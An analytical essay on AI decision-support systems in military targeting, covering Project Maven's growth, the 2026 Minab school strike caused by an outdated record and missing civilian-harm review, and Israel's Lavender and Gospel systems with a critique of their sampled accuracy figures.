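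After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Corps had to do this quickly. According to Manson, the algorithms did not suit Ukraine, its snow or its tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images and called companies including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business to get the models retrained overnight, using pictures of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv. While the Corps was in Europe, it and industry made 62 changes to Maven's capabilities in ten months, about one every five days.

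Probasco also reports that soldiers switched an algorithm off when its accuracy fell. This is good evidence that people don't always accept what the software shows them. Her interviewees were sceptical at first, and seem to have stayed sceptical enough to notice when the tool was failing.

This kind of feedback works best for errors that users can see. An analyst who finds a yellow box around a tractor knows immediately that the model has made a mistake. If the model misses a tank under some trees, there is no box and probably no complaint, unless somebody searches the picture by hand. An exercise can reveal such misses because the organisers know where the tanks are. In a war, users may discover them much later or never. Frequent changes to the model also make auditing harder, because the version that passed a test may not be the one in use a month later.

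The rest of the armed forces may not be able to copy this arrangement. The Corps had an unusually capable officer in O'Callaghan and support from its commanding generals. Some companies worked at a loss or before they had a contract, which they can't do forever. If each engineer could support 50 users, a force with 20,000 users would need 400 engineers, and one with 80,000 would need 1,600. Units would also have to hear about each other's discoveries to benefit from them, for example that an algorithm fails in snow. CSIS cites an April 2025 Government Accountability Office report that criticised duplicated work, restrictive data rules and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its command systems.

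### New jobs and new skills

Probasco attributes much of Maven's success to officers who, like Cukor and O'Callaghan, understood military operations, the technology and government contracting. She recommends career paths that would produce more of them. O'Callaghan has since emphasised data management, saying in War Room (2026), the podcast of the US Army War College, that AI depends on data and on rules that make the data usable. Someone has to decide which sources Maven may draw on, who may see them and what happens when two of them conflict.

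The US Army has begun to turn some of this work into a profession. In December 2025 it announced a career field, 49B, for officers in AI and machine learning, and in January 2026 it opened applications to officers from other fields. Officers in the new field are supposed to build, deploy and maintain AI systems, a job the Army had previously left largely to contractors and a few enthusiasts. It is too early to tell whether the Army will keep them in these posts long enough to become good at the job or keep moving them on, as it did with Patriot crews.

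Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marine Corps is encouraging each command to appoint someone to lead the introduction of Maven. The service held a training summit in August and has put teaching materials on a secure website. The Army's Combined Arms Command said in March 2026 that it would build Maven into its training and education.

Learning to operate the software is probably easier than learning to catch its mistakes, which requires users to recognise a tank without a yellow box around it and to know the conditions in which the software's recognition gets worse. Hawley's warning about Patriot applies here, since analysts who only check the software's boxes get little practice at searching an image from scratch. Regular exercises with the image recognition switched off would maintain that skill and show commanders how much of it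 analysts still had.

### Maven in late 2026

The number of users has grown quickly, but nobody outside the programme seems to know by how much. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimated about 80,000 in June 2026 by combining the earlier figure with Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Manson reported close to 25,000 American personnel in March 2026, although her count may have been some months old by then. The two estimates may also define users differently. At Central Command in 2024, about 13,000 people had accounts, but only about 2,500 logged in at least a few times a week.

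About 5,500 people in the Marine Corps used Maven in the month before the August summit. An agreement of 1 October 2026 then opened it to the whole service, including the reserves. Many of these users may not work on targeting. Terrill mentions that the Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics, supply, readiness and budgeting among Maven's newer uses. Growth in the number of users is therefore poor evidence of how many people it takes to find and approve a target.

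Maven's funding has become more secure. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. He also moved its oversight to the chief digital and AI office. For the 2027 financial year the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. A permanent budget could pay for the engineers and testers whom companies once supplied partly at their own expense.

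Public evidence about Maven's accuracy is out of date. According to 18th Airborne Corps figures that Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers identified tanks correctly about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The figures came from the Corps, which uses Maven, and cover only tanks, and the software has changed many times since. They also don't measure how often a soldier and Maven together get the answer right, which is what matters for a system that leaves the decision to people.

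CSIS nevertheless writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that this was eroding the ability to cross-check. Neither source gives error rates. Manson's argument is plausible if the number of reviewers has not risen with the number of targets, but the Pentagon has not published how many people review them, or for how long. The question became urgent during the 2026 war with Iran, when American forces used Maven in striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

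The Pentagon's inspector general has examined the project twice. A 2022 report covered how the Maven team managed its contracts and recommended that the team document its methods better. A 2023 report covered the security of a network that the project's contractors used. No public audit has measured how many people are needed to run a targeting cell with Maven, or how many of their decisions are wrong.

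## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles were almost certainly American. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it, and American targeting records still listed the building as a military site. Those records went through Maven, so the strike shows how an old mistake can go uncorrected in a fast, partly automated targeting process.

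The satellite images and videos are public, but the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. The fullest account of that inquiry is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials who took part in it. CNN's account, from other unnamed sources, overlaps with this one but stresses different failures.

### The school and the missiles

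In 2013 the school building and the naval base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, as the news site SAN reports. The Los Angeles Times reports that the building work ended in about 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An image from December 2025 apparently shows many people playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarises CNN's reporting. The change is visible in images that companies sell, so seeing it did not require secret intelligence.

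AP (2026) reports that Iranian state media announced school closures at 10:15 on the morning of the strike, and that parents went to collect their children. Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. This suggests that planners had chosen individual buildings, so a stray missile is an unlikely explanation. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the school building was on an American target list. One said that the military had identified it as a factory. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but not whether anyone had confused the school with it. Neither description matches the naval facility in later accounts, so details from the first two weeks need particular caution.

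A video verified by The New York Times (2026) shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base. Just Security reports that fragments from the site looked like Tomahawk parts, and that the United States is the only country in the war known to have the missile. Bloomberg reports that two missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security describes a third that probably landed close by.

The number of dead is also uncertain. Airwars (2026), which tried to identify each victim by name, counts at least 157, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

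Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial American inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The US government has not publicly accepted this finding. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

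### How the record stayed wrong

Specialised analysts often designate a building as a target years before a war. Once it is in the database, it might not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it, a former senior defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. For the Minab strike, Central Command took its coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, according to a source cited by Hürriyet Daily News.

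In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the main database from which the military develops targets. The Los Angeles Times attributes this detail to earlier reporting by Bloomberg. Unlike the Gettysburg's crew, who had failed to report faults in their equipment, this analyst wrote the problem down, but in a place where the people choosing targets would not come across it.

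According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, old imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the separate entrance and the painted yard. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or people checked only that the base was still there. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so the database label may have been older than the image.

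Before the war, staff loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The Decoder reports that Claude, then the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. This conflicts with Manson's account, described earlier, that such models do not find the targets. Whichever account is right, people made the original error when they classified the building as military, years before Maven contained a language model.

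The officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in the steps that follow, but they give much less protection if they all rely on one record than if they check separately. A crew that launches a cruise missile from a ship sees coordinates but cannot see the playground. As in the air-base example, someone needed information from outside that chain, such as a recent photograph or the analyst's note.

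### Too much trust in software, or warnings ignored

Bloomberg's sources say that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If the sources are right, this was a case of automation bias, because an analyst who believes that software checks the age of every record will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record is current.

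According to SAN's summary of CNN's sources, the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, but senior commanders approved strikes despite these warnings. The old intelligence came from two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and a newer AI-supported one meant to replace it. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike.

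These explanations call for different remedies. If staff wrongly believed that Maven checked the data, they needed to know what it did not check, or the developers needed to add the check. If commanders were prepared to override warnings, another warning would do little. Instead, the system could block an outdated record until a named person had reviewed it, or an officer outside the chain of command could have the power to hold the strike.

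Both explanations could still be true, because they may concern different people. A senior commander could have waived the reviews while a junior analyst, unaware of this, assumed the software had found nothing wrong. The flags may also have been easy to see in the databases but hard to see in Maven. That would reconcile the two accounts, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

The content of the warning also matters. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 records carry a flag for old data, and that two of those 400 sites have become schools. A commander who sees the flag learns that the record is old, but not that children are in the building. Ignoring the flag is reckless in a different way from ignoring a warning that the site is now a school. The reporting does not establish whether any commander saw a warning on the Minab record in particular or only knew that many records were out of date.

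*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts updated some records before the war, starting with mobile and higher-threat targets, but left many fixed sites unverified. The Xinhua summary by 袁 adds that senior Pentagon officials kept pressing officers for targets just before the war and in its first weeks. Checking mobile targets first was partly sensible, because a week-old position for a missile launcher may be useless, while a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change, and an analyst who checks only whether the building is still there will miss that.

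A third failure came earlier, when the correction in the 2019 note did not reach the main database. If it had, excessive trust in Maven would have done no harm in this case, and nobody would have had a reason to waive a warning about the school.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for detecting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for what goes into Maven, but added that users often come to understand such a tool differently from how its contract describes it.

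Palantir's statement may be correct about the contract, but it does not settle whether Maven was well designed. If Maven processed the record as intended, the software did not malfunction. Even so, a system that presents a nine-year-old error in the same way as a fact confirmed yesterday makes the error harder to notice. Central Command, however, decided how to use Maven and could have told its staff to check the age of each record themselves. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with clearances at the command's headquarters in Tampa. It is not public whether any of them knew what the staff expected of Maven.

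### The missing civilian-harm review

A civilian-harm team checks who else is in or near a building, while other targeting staff may check only whether it belongs to the enemy. The team maps the surrounding civilian activity, estimates how many people are present and proposes less dangerous ways to strike. In Minab, a team that noticed a school beside the base might have suggested attacking at night, even if it had not realised that the school was on the target list.

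The officials told Bloomberg that no such team reviewed the site. They blamed staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory. Hiring more advisers would not solve the second problem, because advisers cannot prevent mistakes if nobody consults them.

The Pentagon had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. About 200 people once worked on it, according to SAN's summary of ProPublica's reporting. Bloomberg's sources say that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and shrank Central Command's team from ten people to one. ProPublica found that Central Command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

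The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the programme on 13 May. The programme's August 2022 plan had 11 objectives divided into 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives (six by the count in the evaluation's appendix) and partly completed the others. By the deadline at the end of September 2025, it had fully completed none of the objectives.

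Some of the delay came before the cuts. Commands struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions. Only three of ten combatant commands showed that they had at least partly included the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans. The system Central Command lost was therefore still unfinished.

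In February 2025 two senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing parts of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but commands acted as though he had. They lost or reassigned staff, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due in October 2025. The Army also stopped funding instructors who taught "red teams", groups that challenge a plan's assumptions, partly to prevent mistakes about a target's identity. News reports mostly describe the cuts as Hegseth's order, but according to the inspector general, much of the capacity disappeared before any decision was announced, which makes it harder to say who decided to give it up.

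The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands added that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and takes staff away from other work. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department was meeting its legal duties and did not need a plan to ensure this. The inspector general classed the recommendations as unresolved. The evaluation ended in September 2025, five months before the strike, so it describes the condition of the safeguards but cannot establish why this one failed.

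The officials who spoke to Bloomberg do not know whether a review would have caught the error. The school operated openly and was visible in commercial images, so mapping where civilians were could have revealed the mistake. But if The Decoder is right that several earlier reviews left it in place, another could have done the same, especially if it started from the same database. The cuts removed a good chance of catching the mistake, though nobody can quantify that chance. A former Pentagon official was therefore too confident in telling Hürriyet Daily News that the strike was a natural result of the administration's changes.

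### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. We can't tell from this average how long anyone spent deciding whether to strike the school.

Targeting staff work in parallel, so a rate of one target every 86 seconds does not mean that each target gets only 86 seconds of review. If each review takes 30 minutes, about 21 are under way at any moment. Staff also do much of the work in advance, and the Minab building had been in the records for years.

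Careful checking at this tempo needs a lot of labour. Reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 staff hours if one person spends half an hour on each. To finish within the 24 hours, an army would need 21 people working at all times, or about 42 on 12-hour shifts. If it began a week earlier, eight people working ten hours a day could finish in time. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer reviews, again assuming ten-hour days.

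| Review per target | Staff hours for 1,000 targets | Ten reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 83 | Less than 1 day | About 8 days |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 5 days | 50 days |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 20 days | 200 days |

A team of ten could therefore have given every first-day target half an hour in five days, while one person would have needed seven weeks. These figures are rough, because the ten people at Central Command presumably had other duties and a proper map of civilian life may take much longer than half an hour. A civilian-harm adviser would also need to spend little time on a launcher in the desert but a lot on a building that is in a town and has an old record. If 200 of the 1,000 targets were like that building, reviewing them would take 100 hours, or a day for ten people.

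Keeping this up for a whole campaign is harder. The Pentagon reported 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional site's summary of reporting by The Atlantic. Spending half an hour on each target would take 6,500 hours, or 65 days for a team of ten working ten hours a day.

Even so, 500 hours is little work for a force preparing a major war. Commanders could have used some of the time Maven saved to check more records. Bloomberg's sources say instead that the demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time left to finalise targets.

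### What UN investigators concluded

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion than any official has given in describing the Pentagon's inquiry. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack, along with another American strike the same day, amounted to a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

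This judgment depends partly on which of the two explanations for the error is right. A commander who approved the strike knowing that a record was unreliable seems closer to reckless, while an analyst who wrongly thought that Maven had checked the record seems closer to careless. If CNN's sources are right, the UN's phrase is easier to defend. The unreleased inquiry, which included interviews with service members involved in the strike, should contain much better evidence than either set of leaks.

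The Pentagon has declined to comment on the UN report. Asked about the strike more generally, a senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". That addresses the charge of a deliberate attack on a school but not the UN's criticism about verification, since an army can fail to verify a target without meaning to hit civilians.

Human Rights Watch (2026) called for compensation and, where appropriate, prosecutions. It noted that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. Amnesty International also called the strike unlawful, and SAN reports that it urged Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. The school's position beside a naval base put the children in more danger, but the attacker still had a duty to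 check the target.

### After the strike

The officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Some corrections followed quickly, but there were also long delays.

Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This was fairly fast feedback, and it shows that such a check was technically possible. But no public figures show how many bad records the function finds or misses. Staff who once wrongly expected Maven to catch old data now have a better reason to expect it, so they may look less carefully at whatever the new check passes. The check would also do little to stop a commander from approving flagged targets to save time.

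The military's own review went more slowly. After a strike, analysts assess the battle damage in up to three stages. In the first two, they check basic points, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, usually done by the DIA, they examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that staff finished the first two stages within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources also say that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders were still striking Iran and could have learned from the interviews.

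A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the incident needed an independent investigation by someone outside Central Command, and that this replaced the third stage and could not run alongside it. Another of Cohen's sources insisted that both could have happened at once. That source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" and wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director lost his job after that. Concern for independence and fear of embarrassment may both have played a part, but neither required withholding useful lessons from officers who were choosing the next targets.

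The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the inquiry was "coming to an end", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The US official who spoke to Cohen said the later delay happened because the failures went back years and involved many layers. This explanation is plausible given the history of the record, but it would not have prevented the Pentagon from publishing preliminary findings.

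On 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the investigation's findings within a week. On 24 July a letter to Hegseth, posted by Senator Kaine's office (2026), raised the preselected target lists and the analyst's concern from 2019. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again on 8 October. That month, sources said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates.

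Both chambers have tried to use the annual defence policy bill to obtain the Pentagon's report on the Minab strike. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft seeks to compel release of the report and other civilian-harm investigations. In October negotiators were still working on a joint text. The House wording is weak because the 30 days begin only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon can keep describing the investigation as unfinished. It also wouldn't require the Pentagon to make the report public.

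Central Command has meanwhile shown some renewed interest in reducing civilian harm. In October it held a symposium on the subject in Tampa with technical experts and foreign allies, and a spokesman said this reflected Cooper's promise to strengthen the work. A symposium can spread good methods, but staff are still needed to apply them to each target.

On 22 November, after the midterms, 72news.ru reported, again drawing on The Atlantic, that there was still no official explanation of what caused the strike. The article also described a memo of 3 March in which Hegseth withdrew support for congressional visits to Central Command's region unless he personally approved them. Senator Chris Murphy asked to see the air base in Qatar that houses one of the command's headquarters, and the Pentagon refused.

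## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza: brief approval and checking by sample

The Minab strike apparently began with one outdated record that nobody corrected. Israeli intelligence officers say the army used a list of tens of thousands of names in Gaza knowing that about one in ten was wrong. Most public knowledge of the list comes from unnamed officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, after the war began in October 2023. The Israeli military rejects much of their account.

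### One system for places, another for people

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender are decision-support systems. The Gospel proposes places to bomb, and Lavender rates how likely people are to belong to an armed group.

The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, describes the Gospel as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm learned to spot a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. The Gospel outputs a location and a recommendation to strike it. If an analyst accepts the recommendation, a senior officer adds the location to the target bank, the military's store of targets ready for attack.

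Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100, as Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (2024). Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and it then searched for similar patterns in the rest of the population. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing phone or address, could raise someone's score. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, so they could add people to the list by lowering that threshold, without any new information about them.

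A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. If someone was on the list by mistake, the army could therefore bomb a house where no militant lived.

### What took 20 seconds

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., explained that 37,000 was the peak and that the number rose and fell with the threshold. The figure is not the number of people the army attacked. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name.

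B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, confirming that the target was a man, which he could tell by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant the software had probably made a mistake. After this check he had permission to bomb, subject to an estimate of how many civilians would die. Two officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

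The 20 seconds therefore covered one identity check rather than the whole approval. But the later estimate of civilian deaths did not include another check of whether the man was a militant, and Abraham's sources knew of no other step that would have caught a civilian man mistaken for one.

Checking for women could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife. But according to B., most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that militants had given to a son, an older brother or some other man. If 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 20 of those are women, the check removes the 20 and leaves 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls only from 10 to 8.2 per cent.

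The Washington Post found a wider range of practice, with analysts spending anywhere from three minutes to five hours vetting a recommendation. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of supporting intelligence from human sources or analysts, and the army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. The Post's reporting therefore supports Abraham's account of the male-only check but suggests that it was one practice among several. Twenty seconds is probably how long some officers spent on junior targets, not an average for all targets. Nobody has published an average, or the share of names that reviewers rejected.

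In some cases reported in 2025, people did catch errors. Software had mistaken a list of high-school pupils taking an exam for a list of possible militants, which could have turned about 1,000 teenagers into targets. In another case, someone noticed by chance that a machine translation had made an innocent phone call sound incriminating. A person had to look at the original material to catch either error, and a 20-second check of a man's voice does not involve doing that.

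### The Israeli military's account

The military openly promoted the Gospel in November 2023. It announced that the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, and quoted a senior intelligence official who said the resulting strikes did minimal damage to non-combatants.

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) takes a very different position on Lavender. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and they require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands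 of people in their homes. It later told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate.

The IDF and the officers may disagree partly because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if commanders relaxed the rules or units ignored them.

The denial of prediction is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture and the denial conflict unless he was describing another program or the IDF defines "predict" very narrowly.

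Many news outlets repeated Abraham's figures, but this does not confirm them. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems, although it finds that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy. The Post's interviews make it more credible that Lavender scored people and that checks became weaker, but the figures of 37,000 and 90 per cent depend on a small number of anonymous officers.

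### The arithmetic of a sample

The 90 per cent figure comes from a check made before the army approved the list for general use. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged about nine in ten to be correct. The exact sample size, the threshold in use and the checkers' instructions are not public.

If 90 per cent accuracy held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong. For an assumed sample of 300, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. The error rate could plausibly lie between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. A sample of 1,200 would halve the margin.

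Sample size was therefore not the main weakness. A few hundred names give a reasonable estimate, provided they are drawn at random from the list the army later uses and the checkers can tell which names are correct.

The checkers may not have been able to detect some of Lavender's mistakes. They presumably compared its results with intelligence files, which can contain the same mistakes. If both Lavender and a file link a phone to a militant who has given it to his brother, the checkers would count the brother as a correctly identified militant.

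The definition of "member" creates a bigger problem. Abraham describes the 90 per cent in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and in another as the share of targets who belonged to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so many people could have a connection to it without being fighters. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. Suppose the checkers accepted 270 of 300 names, but 30 of those 270 were police officers or civil defence workers. If only fighters count, accuracy was 80 per cent, and at that rate a list of 37,000 would contain 7,400 wrong names. Checking more names by the same definition would not reveal these errors.

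The sample is also weak evidence about names that officers added later by lowering the threshold. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". In an invented example, the sample comes from a list of 10,000 people with high scores, 90 per cent of them militants. Officers then lower the threshold and add another 10,000 people, 60 per cent of them militants. The list now has 5,000 wrong names instead of 1,000, and its accuracy has fallen to 75 per cent, although the check was sound when staff made it.

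There is some reason to suspect this happened. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, but +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) reported that Israel estimated there were about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad members could account for the difference, but only if Lavender found most members of both groups, including junior ones whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war. It seems at least as likely that the list, at its longest, was based on a lower threshold or a looser definition than the sample. Israel's estimate may also have been too low.

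People's behavior was changing too. According to UN figures that +972 cites, 1.7 million people in Gaza had left their homes by late November. Frequent changes of address may have distinguished some militants in peacetime, but during the war most civilians were also moving. They were losing phones and lending them to relatives. Unless the developers adjusted for this, civilians' scores would have risen, and a check from October could not show how accurate Lavender was in December.

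Even a perfect estimate of the error rate would not identify which names outside the sample were wrong. A light bulb factory can accept this because customers can return the bad bulbs. One of Abraham's sources said the army also treated mistakes "statistically". But the IDF's stated rules require each target to be examined individually, which a sample cannot replace. Emelie Andersin argues in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that checking whether a target is male can never satisfy the legal duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, published the piece in 2025.

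The best defence of Lavender is that people make mistakes too. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". One reserve officer said he ran a live comparison in which AI was right more often than intelligence officers. But the Post reports that an internal audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer. Neither result includes published figures, and neither test compared a careful analyst working alone with the same analyst using Lavender.

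The death toll cannot show whether the 90 per cent figure is correct either. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* states that, by Israel's own military data, five out of six Palestinians killed up to May 2025 were civilians. If every name on a list were correct but each strike also killed five civilians, the civilian share would be five out of six. So a high civilian share could result from a very accurate list combined with a permissive rule about who else may be killed, or from an inaccurate list.

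### From building a case to reviewing a queue

Before the war, an analyst who proposed killing someone at home had to gather evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and establish when he was there. The army called this process incrimination. The rules for the target bank also called for two independent sources and approval by a senior officer and a military lawyer. The work was slow, but the analyst who did it knew where the evidence was weak.

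An analyst working through Lavender's list started with a name that already had a score and, in effect, looked for a reason to remove it. Finding a reason may take more knowledge than doing the work by hand, as with overruling Patriot's computer, and 20 seconds is too short to apply that knowledge. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

But in interviews published in 2026, Israeli reserve officers said that analysts had abandoned many AI tools because they could not understand how the tools ranked targets. A developer said that, to get around this resistance, a respected former analyst checked the software's targets first and the screen showed her name. Analysts trusted targets with her name on them, but redid the work from scratch if they saw only the model's output. Using her name saved time, and her check may have been a good one, but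 it also made the second reviewer less likely to look for her mistakes.

Senior commanders had even less information. According to the Post, their intelligence reports did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and those from people. An analyst could open the underlying information, but a commander who wanted to question the software's findings could not tell which ones they were.

By October 2023, 60 per cent of Unit 8200's staff had engineering or technology jobs, twice as many as ten years earlier. The unit had also cut its Arabic specialists. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic-language software missed important slang. For instance, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings. People who knew the slang were well placed to notice such errors, so losing them weakened both the analysis and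 the feedback on the software.

Two former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on technology had also made it harder for analysts to warn their superiors, which they considered a significant reason Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit and championed its use of AI, said in September 2024 that he would step down, amid questions about the failure to foresee the attack rather than about Lavender.

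### Fewer analysts or more targets

No published figures show whether the total number of people working on targets fell. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the targeting division the army set up in 2019 had hundreds of officers and soldiers. The Post reports that about 300 people staffed the "target factory" around the clock early in the war. Neither number includes everyone who collected the intelligence or built the software.

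Kochavi's better-known claim is that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. Comparing these figures gives a misleading 730-fold increase. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken over a century to prepare at 50 a year, so the lower figure must describe a quiet period or one kind of target. Kochavi also did not compare staff numbers.

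The number of targets that Israel struck in each war is more informative. The daily rates below follow from totals that +972 compiled.

| War | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

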